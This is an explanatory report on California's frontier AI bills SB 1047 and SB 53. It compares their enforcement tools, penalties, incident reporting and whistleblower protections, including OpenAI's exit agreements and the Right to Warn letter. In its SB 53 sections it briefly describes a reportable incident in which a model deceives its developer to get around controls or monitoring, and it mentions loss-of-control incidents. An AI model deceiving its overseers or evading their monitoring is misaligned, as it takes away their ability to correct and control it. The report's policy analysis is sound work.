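# Enforcement before harm and whistleblower protections in California's frontier AI bills

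## Enforcement before and after a harm, and the California bills

The California Legislature has twice passed a bill to prevent disasters that advanced artificial intelligence could cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in September 2024 and signed a narrower successor, SB 53, a year later. Both bills were written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, and concern developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

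Much of the argument over the two bills is about timing. Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by the state against a developer that has breached a safety duty, even though no harm has occurred. Post-harm liability is legal responsibility that a developer bears only after its model has caused or contributed to harm. Both bills also protected employees who report dangers at their companies, because the state can act before an accident only if someone tells it about the danger.

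### Two restaurants

A county health inspector visits a restaurant, finds warm chicken in a broken refrigerator, and closes the kitchen until the owner replaces the refrigerator. Nobody has fallen ill, and the inspector does not have to show that anybody would have, because the chicken was warmer than the food code allows. Another restaurant has the same fault but is not inspected. It serves the chicken, and a customer spends a week in hospital and sues. A court then has to decide whether the owner was careless and whether the carelessness caused the illness. If so, the owner pays the customer's hospital bills and lost wages.

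An inspector will sometimes close a kitchen that would never have hurt anyone, and a lawsuit always comes too late to protect the customer who brings it. Lawsuits can also prevent harm indirectly, because an owner who expects to pay for a poisoning has a reason to buy a new refrigerator. Lawyers call this deterrence, and Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, based its position on SB 1047 on it. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, the company asked legislators to replace most of the bill's pre-harm enforcement with a "deterrence model", in which the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and let them choose their own precautions.

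Restaurants are subject to enforcement both before and after a harm, and the positions of the main parties to the SB 1047 dispute also overlapped. Anthropic wanted to keep some enforcement before a harm. Newsom (2024), in his veto message, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Anthropic and Newsom disagreed with Wiener about how much the state should demand in advance, and on what evidence.

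The comparison with food safety is imperfect in two ways. Food codes rest on long experience with bacteria, whereas Anthropic described AI safety as a young field in which best practices are still a matter of original research, so nobody can yet write rules for it as precise as a required refrigerator temperature. The harms at issue are also much larger than food poisoning, and compensation would repair much less of the damage. SB 1047 dealt with "critical harm", its term for disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk of specified AI disasters involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

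### Penalties, injunctions and negligence suits

A civil penalty is a sum that a lawbreaker pays to the state, not to victims, without a criminal conviction. It punishes the breach itself, so a legislature can impose one for a missing document whether or not anyone was harmed. Under the California bills, the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, has to sue to collect it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows only the Attorney General, not private citizens, to bring that suit.

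Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant it before any damage occurs, and a company that defies it risks punishment for contempt of court. It can be more effective than a penalty against a rich developer, which could pay the penalty and carry on. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) includes injunctive relief among the remedies the Attorney General can seek. Both bills also let employees ask a court for an injunction when an employer retaliates against them.

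The poisoned customer would sue for negligence. The customer must prove that the restaurant owed a duty of reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible party would take in the circumstances, and that it fell short. The customer must also prove that this failure caused the illness and that real damage followed. An injured person can sue without waiting for the Attorney General, and keeps the damages. A customer who wasn't injured has no claim for damages, even if the restaurant was reckless.

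Neither bill replaced existing tort law. That law's reach is less clear when a third party uses a product as a weapon. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. Anthropic argued that an AI developer is different because it can, in principle, train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. On this view, SB 1047 was mostly a way to clarify and strengthen tort law.

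Reasonable care, the standard used in injury suits, can also apply before a harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to use reasonable care when they planned, tested and released a model, even if the model never hurt anyone. Readers therefore can't tell much about when the state may step in just from seeing "reasonable care" in a bill.

### From honesty to a licence

A legislature that decides to act before a harm occurs still has to choose how far to go. Its options can be roughly ranked by how much of the judgement about what is safe they shift to the state.

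Under the most basic requirement, a developer publishes a plan for how it will test its models and address dangers, and it faces a penalty if it lies about following the plan. SB 1047 called this plan a safety and security protocol, and SB 53 calls its counterpart a frontier AI framework. The developer chooses the standards in the plan, and the state does not grade them.

Anthropic proposed roughly this for SB 1047, and the burden would have been modest because several companies already had such plans. Its letter listed its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and noted that 16 companies had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such plans. SB 53 is near this end of the scale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the approach "very light-touch"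 and points out that the bill prescribes no particular standards. However, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty even if it never lied about it.

A duty to have an adequate plan goes further than a duty to be honest about the plan, because someone other than the developer decides whether the plan is good enough. SB 1047 imposed this duty by requiring the protocol to set out protections that, if carried out, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. Much of the dispute over the bill was about this requirement, which meant that a company could fail by the state's standard and not only by its own. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

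SB 1047 would have required an annual audit by an outside auditor from 2026. An earlier version of SB 53 also required outside audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them in response to opposition. How demanding an audit is depends on whether the auditor checks that a company follows its plan or judges whether the plan is any good.

An order to stop halts the training, use or release of a particular model. The Attorney General can ask a judge to issue one as an injunction, or the legislature can give that power to an agency, which can usually act faster than a court. AB 1, a bill that reached the Legislature in December 2026, would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue such orders, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Even Anthropic's pared-down proposal of 2024 would have let the state act against an imminent, catastrophic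 risk to public safety.

The strictest option is a licence, which requires developers to get state approval before they train or release a model. Developers must show that a model is safe to get a licence, whereas without a licensing requirement the state must show that a model is dangerous to stop it. If officials don't act on an application, the developer can't proceed. Restaurants need a similar permit before they open. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a licence. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis intended to correct misconceptions about the earlier bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime".

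Liability after a harm can accompany any of these measures. Anthropic paired the honesty duty with a rule that, if a catastrophe occurred, the quality of a company's plan would count in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

### Why acting early takes inside information

After a catastrophe, much of the evidence is available to people outside the company. There are victims and investigators, and injured people who sue can demand the company's documents. Before a catastrophe, nearly all the evidence is inside the company, in test results, engineers' messages and the behaviour of models the public has never used. A health inspector can check a restaurant by walking in with a thermometer, but the Attorney General cannot tell from outside a company whether it ran the tests in its published plan. Even punishing a false statement requires the state to find out what is true.

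In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with that letter and presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations. A year later *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom had commissioned, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. It named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and public disclosure as the key instruments for changing that.

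None of these channels can fully replace the others. A company writes its own disclosures and has reasons to make them flattering, and an outside evaluator may see only what the company agrees to show. Employees see the work every day, but they may lose their jobs for speaking up, or may have signed confidentiality agreements that forbid it. Whistleblower law reduces that risk by barring employers from punishing employees who report and from using those agreements to stop them.

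There is also a legal reason why these protections accompany enforcement before a harm. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. If no law requires a developer to follow its safety plan, an employee who sees it abandon the plan may have no violation to report. Adding safety duties therefore widens what employees can safely disclose, and removing them narrows it unless legislators also protect warnings about danger regardless of whether a law was broken.

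Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024. Under its proposed amendments, the state would have enforced little beyond requirements that developers publish a plan, follow it and be honest about it, so Anthropic asked that the whistleblower section cover false statements and breaches of the plan. It warned that broader wording could lead to leaks of intellectual property for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

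### Which models and which companies

Bommasani and colleagues describe frontier models as the most capable of the foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many applications. Their examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok-3, along with Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the California debate is still mainly about the American companies on the list.

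Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, both bills set a threshold of more than 10^26 operations used to train a model. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of that, so SB 1047 was written for models that did not yet exist. It also set a cost threshold of more than $100 million for the computing power used in training. SB 53 has no cost threshold but reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenues.

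Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered, or more so. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that thresholds are often imperfect but thought them necessary. Newsom also said that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which is why the state's AI law matters far beyond its borders.

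### Timeline

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, as Bustamante recorded in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024).
- 15 August 2024: Wiener amended the bill after hearing from industry. Tech Policy Press, which kept a running record of the bill, lists among the changes a narrower power for the Attorney General to seek civil penalties before a harm, and a standard of "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance".
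- 28 and 29 August 2024: The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the same month Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead an expert working group on frontier AI.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduced SB 53, by the date in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws.
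- 17 June 2025: The working group published its final report, after a draft in March.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 took effect, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).
- 7 December 2026: Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. The announcement, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), gave as a reason that most public knowledge of that year's loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (2026).

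## What the state could do before a harm under SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 changed so often in 2024 that many claims about its enforcement are true of only some versions. The two versions that matter most are the 3 July text, which companies spent that summer trying to change, and the text that both houses passed at the end of August and Newsom vetoed.

A developer might promise in its safety plan to test whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, then skip the test to meet a launch date. If an employee told the Attorney General a week before the launch, when nobody had been harmed, the Attorney General's options would depend on whether the July text of SB 1047, its August text or SB 53 applied. The later texts are not weaker in every respect.

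### Which models SB 1047 covered in July 2024

The July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) applied to "covered models", those trained using more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing. The developer estimated the cost itself, but had to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company therefore couldn't get under the threshold by training at lower cost on its own computers.

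As computing became cheaper, developers could have used more than 10^26 operations without reaching the $100 million threshold. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million, for example, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a new state office could have changed the operations threshold, but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that legislators might have to revisit the dollar figure if cheaper models proved capable of critical harm.

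A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data. If the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the company became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties.

### Duties before training

Most of the duties began before training, when there was no model to inspect. The developer had to protect its systems against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated hackers, and build in a way to shut the model down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, send the state a copy and put senior staff in charge of following it. The protocol had to specify tests, and the results that would show the model was safe enough, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

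An earlier version of SB 1047, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024, went further. It required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it couldn't, and an unreasonable risk remained despite its safeguards, it could not train the model. By June the bill instead excused developers from its other requirements if they could show in advance that a model would not be dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer couldn't know whether a model was dangerous without training it, and couldn't train it until it knew. The Assembly committee also found it confusing to require developers to judge a model that did not exist. It removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model had the same duties. The July version prohibited releasing a dangerous model but not training one.

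The bill required a protocol that, if followed, would provide "reasonable assurance" that the resulting model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It defined reasonable assurance only as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty", so a court would have had to decide how much less. Because the standard applied to the protocol's content, a developer could have broken the law even by following its protocol, if that protocol was inadequate.

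### Duties before and after release

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer also had to ensure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An earlier draft had required developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly committee concluded from Merriam-Webster's definition that this arguably required a developer only to try, and replaced it with a plain prohibition.

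This was still not a licence, since the developer made the judgement itself and the state had to go to court if it disagreed.

After releasing a model, the developer had to certify that it was complying with the law, first within 30 days and then every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate under penalty of perjury. From 2028 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor each year. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, meaning certain kinds of event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. These included the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, even if the thief hadn't yet used the model.

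The duty to be able to shut a model down worried open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to copy and can't recall the copies. In June the Assembly committee rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without having to reach modified copies outside its control. That made the duty workable, but it also meant that a shutdown would do little about a model whose weights were already public, so the state would have had to act before release to be of much use.

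The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut off that customer's access.

### The Frontier Model Division

The July version of SB 1047 would have created an office called the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board. The division would have read developers' certificates, published summaries of what it found, and advised the Attorney General about possible violations. It would also have written guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, published anonymised incident reports, and charged developers fees to cover its costs.

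The division could not sue a developer, impose a penalty or block a release. Developers only had to "consider" its guidance. Its one clearly binding power was to change the computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. Its guidance might also have carried weight in court, because the division was to draft model jury instructions on how to judge the rigour of a developer's protocol and compare it with those of similar developers. The state's judges could decide whether to adopt the instructions.

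### What the Attorney General could do in July 2024

Any failure to meet a developer's duties, such as not having a required protocol, was unlawful, and from 2026 the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for it without showing that it had hurt or endangered anyone.

Before any harm, the July version allowed the state to take money from a developer but usually not to stop the developer. A judge could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

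In the biological weapons example, the Attorney General could have sued for a penalty over the skipped test straight away. To stop the launch, the Attorney General would have had to show that the model was an imminent risk or a threat to public safety. Skipping the test wouldn't prove that, since nobody would know what the model could do without it. A developer that had run the test and hidden an alarming result would have been easier to stop than one that had skipped it.

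The bill also required courts to hold a group of affiliated companies jointly responsible for a penalty if the group had structured itself to limit liability unreasonably and this would prevent the state from collecting. Developers couldn't use contracts to shift liability to their customers. Both rules remained in the final version.

### The penalty in dollars

The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for each later violation it was 30%. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. The bill covered newly trained models only if they cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation involving such a model was in effect at least $10 million.

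The maximum penalty rose with the size of the training run. A developer that used $1 billion of computing power could owe up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a second. These limits did not depend on the developer's revenue or on how much harm it had done. The bill had no formula for setting a penalty below the maximum, so a judge could have imposed a token penalty for a late document and a much larger one for a skipped test. The bill originally based the penalty on a broader set of costs, and in June the Assembly committee was still describing it as based on all the costs of developing a model except labour.

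### The August 2024 amendments

The percentages stayed the same in August, but the conditions for a penalty changed. Under the text the Legislature passed, a developer that broke its safety duties faced this penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin presented the change as a response to concerns about "premature enforcement". Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic had asked for much larger cuts to enforcement before a harm.

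The condition did not require a critical harm, so a violation that caused any property damage, even far less than $500 million, would have met it. An imminent danger was also enough, even if no harm had happened yet. The wording left some doubt about whether "imminent" applied to a "threat to public safety" or only to a "risk". The Attorney General could seek penalties without meeting the condition from operators of computing clusters and from auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the auditing rules, although the maximum for a first violation was $50,000, far below the maximum for developers.

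Court orders, by contrast, became easier to seek. The August version listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" among the things the Attorney General could ask for, with no requirement of harm or imminent risk. (Declaratory relief is a ruling that a company is breaking the law, without an order to act.) The amendments deleted the references to shutting down and deleting models, but a judge could still grant "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which could presumably have included a shutdown.

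However, injunctions would not have been easy to get. Calvin noted that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and described the bar as "high but reachable when truly necessary". On this account, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to delay the launch in the biological weapons example until the developer ran its test, arguing that releasing an untested model could do damage that no later payment would repair. The judge might well have asked for evidence that the model was dangerous, which the developer had failed to produce. If the developer had merely filed an audit report late, the Attorney General would probably have got neither an injunction nor a penalty.

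Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. The new standard, borrowed from negligence law, moved attention from the result to the precautions. The final text listed four things for a court to weigh when it decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
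- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers would have helped a company whose plan was as good as its competitors', because a court might have found it hard to fault that plan even if all the plans were poor.

The amendments also relaxed the testing duty. Instead of naming its tests and passing results before training, a developer had to describe a testing procedure in advance and then record the tests it ran before release. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, so a developer may not be able to specify every test at the start. Annual certificates became "statements of compliance" and no longer carried the penalty of perjury.

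The July version of SB 1047 banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The August version required an unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable one, a test that would have been harder for the state to meet. It also extended the ban to a company's internal use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A developer would have broken the law by using a dangerous model to write its own software, even if it never released the model.

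### What survived the amendments

The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency: updating the computing thresholds, setting rules for auditors and issuing guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The rules for auditors became binding, but developers still only had to consider the guidance. A board, expanded from five members to nine, had to approve the agency's rules and guidance before they took effect. Its members had to include experts in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety.

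The amended bill kept the annual audits but moved their start date up from 2028 to 2026. The agency had until January 2027 to issue its first rules for auditors, so the first audits might have taken place before those rules existed.

Developers still had to be able to shut a model down, but they now had to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. An abrupt shutdown could cause harm if, for example, a hospital or power company had come to depend on the model.

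The Attorney General would have received more information than under the July version. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full versions on request. Incident reports would have gone directly to the Attorney General, still within 72 hours. But the state would have lost the power to impose penalties for most of developers' failures before a harm.

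### SB 53

SB 53 dropped the idea that a court should decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough. As passed by the California Legislature in September 2025, it requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The company chooses its own approach to ten subjects and must describe it in the framework. The subjects include how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

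SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to publish before acting on the change. A company that found a promised test inconvenient could therefore remove the test from its framework, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. Removing the test would be legal, though the publicity might embarrass the company and a false explanation would be illegal.

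When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months by default.

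SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A false or misleading statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline sounds like a way to get help before anyone is hurt, but it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Of the law's four kinds of incident, three require that harm has already occurred:

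- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The fourth does not. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

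If a large developer breaks these rules, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month is one violation or thirty. The $1 million maximum is a tenth of SB 1047's maximum for a first violation if the computing power cost $100 million, and a hundredth if it cost $1 billion. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, it is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

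SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, but its section on penalties applies only to large developers. A start-up that trains a model above the computing threshold before it earns much money must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not authorize the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a developer that breaks its safety duties. The law leaves remedies under other statutes intact, so the Attorney General could perhaps seek one under a general law such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the state to sue to stop unlawful business practices.

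In one respect, though, SB 53 is stricter than the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for a broken promise even if nobody was harmed or in imminent danger. If the developer in the biological weapons example had written the test into its framework but skipped it before launching the model, it would owe up to $1 million. Under the vetoed bill, it would have owed nothing unless the state could show harm, an imminent risk or a threat to public safety. But SB 53 gives the state no specific power to delay the launch.

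According to a September 2025 floor analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff to enforce an earlier version of the bill, and could not do so without extra funding. That version would have had the Attorney General receive incident reports, a job later given to the Office of Emergency Services.

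### The late cuts to SB 53

SB 53 was stricter until legislators narrowed it between mid-July and early September 2025 to meet opponents' objections. In its analysis of 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the planned outside audits had been removed.

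The cuts to incident reporting may matter more for enforcement before a harm. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of the bill that treated any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, as a critical safety incident. Under the final text of SB 53, it is one only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone had been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

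Legislators narrowed two other kinds of incident in the same way. Originally, loss of control of a model counted even if it caused only financial or property damage, and a model's deception of its developer counted even if it did not show an increased catastrophic risk. The state can still learn of a danger through the deception clause before an accident, but a developer must now judge how much the deception increased the risk before it knows whether it must report.

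Other cuts reduced what developers must disclose publicly and what the Attorney General can decide. Developers would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but now they send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General would have been able to update by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will make recommendations to the Legislature each year, and any change will require a new law. In early September, the Assembly committee was still describing a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models, but the final text does not include it.

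One change widened the law by lowering the number of people a catastrophic risk had to kill or seriously injure, from more than 100 in the July version to more than 50 in the final version.

### The three versions compared

| | SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 1047, passed August 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Same | More than 10^26 operations; main duties and penalties only above $500 million in revenue |
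| Standard for the safety plan | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Set by the developer |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | Yes, and on most internal use | No |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
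| Must harm occur before a report is due? | No | No | Yes, except for some deception by a model |
| Maximum penalty for breaching safety duties | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Same | $1 million per violation |
| Penalty without harm? | Yes | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Yes |
| Injunction for the state | Only after harm, or for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Yes, under the ordinary rules for injunctions | No specific power |
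| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board | Office of Emergency Services receives reports |

The differences look larger if the developer follows its plan but the plan is inadequate. Suppose the plan includes only a weak test for biological weapons, which the developer runs as described. Under the July 2024 version, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty by arguing that the plan did not provide reasonable assurance. Under the August version, the state could have argued that the plan fell short of reasonable care, pointed to better tests at other companies and asked for an injunction. Under SB 53, the developer has not broken the law as long as it published the plan and described it honestly.

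Other states, including New York and Illinois, have since put similar duties on frontier developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans, incident reports and lawsuits by the state's Attorney General. Under the terms Hochul announced at the signing, developers must report an incident within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office is closer to the division Wiener dropped from SB 1047 in August 2024 than to anything in SB 53.

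## What the bills required on whistleblowing

California had a general whistleblower law long before either AI bill. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers in every industry from punishing employees for reporting a suspected violation of law, or from adopting policies that prevent such reports. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1221* (2025), a proposal to amend the section, employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

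The section protects a cook who reports that the chicken in a restaurant's refrigerator is too warm, because the food code sets a maximum temperature. It offered much less protection to an AI engineer who learned in early 2024 that a company had released a model without checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. No statute required that check, so the engineer would have had trouble naming a law the company had broken.

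The three organisations that sponsored SB 53 argued in a letter that the law already protects employees in established industries who report a safety hazard, because the hazard probably violates some existing rule. But AI was "a nearly unregulated industry", where dangerous behaviour might be legal. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the letter in its April 2025 analysis of the bill. Bommasani and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in the report that Newsom commissioned, warning that actions that clearly pose a risk and break company policy "may not violate any existing laws". Supporters of the bill cited this passage in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

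### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts were a second obstacle. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach of it.

An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper estimated that this was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could therefore do serious financial damage to a critic without suing.

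Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* includes a reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it. He said he had not known about this, but "i should have".

In a 23 May memo to former employees, seen by CNBC and reported by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit paperwork. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception where the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other. Confidentiality agreements, which are standard at many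 technology companies, stayed in place.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, had by then refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at stake at about $2 million and reported that Kokotajlo gave it less weight than the "freedom to speak up". OpenAI's later promise covered people who hadn't signed, but Kokotajlo had to decide before it was made. Even after refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the company's confidentiality agreements and could not reveal some information.

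### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's memo, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter that the Assembly committee later quoted at the start of its analysis of SB 1047. TIME counted 11 current or former OpenAI employees among the 13 signatories, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

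Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

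They addressed their demands to AI companies and not to legislators. They asked each company to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop using employees' vested financial benefits to punish it
- set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
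- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last demand was the most controversial, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that employees should use a company's anonymous process first once it had an adequate one, but thought employees should remain free to go to the public until then.

Both California bills protected reports to certain officials and required at least some companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel, but neither gave employees a specific right to take their concerns to a newspaper. An employee in Kokotajlo's position who wanted to criticise OpenAI in public would have gained little from either bill.

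### Who could report what under SB 1047

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an early version of the bill's whistleblower clause, which protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was violating the bill. That version did not protect employees who warned of a danger when the developer had broken no rule, a gap the open letter had identified two weeks earlier. Wiener agreed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the protections.

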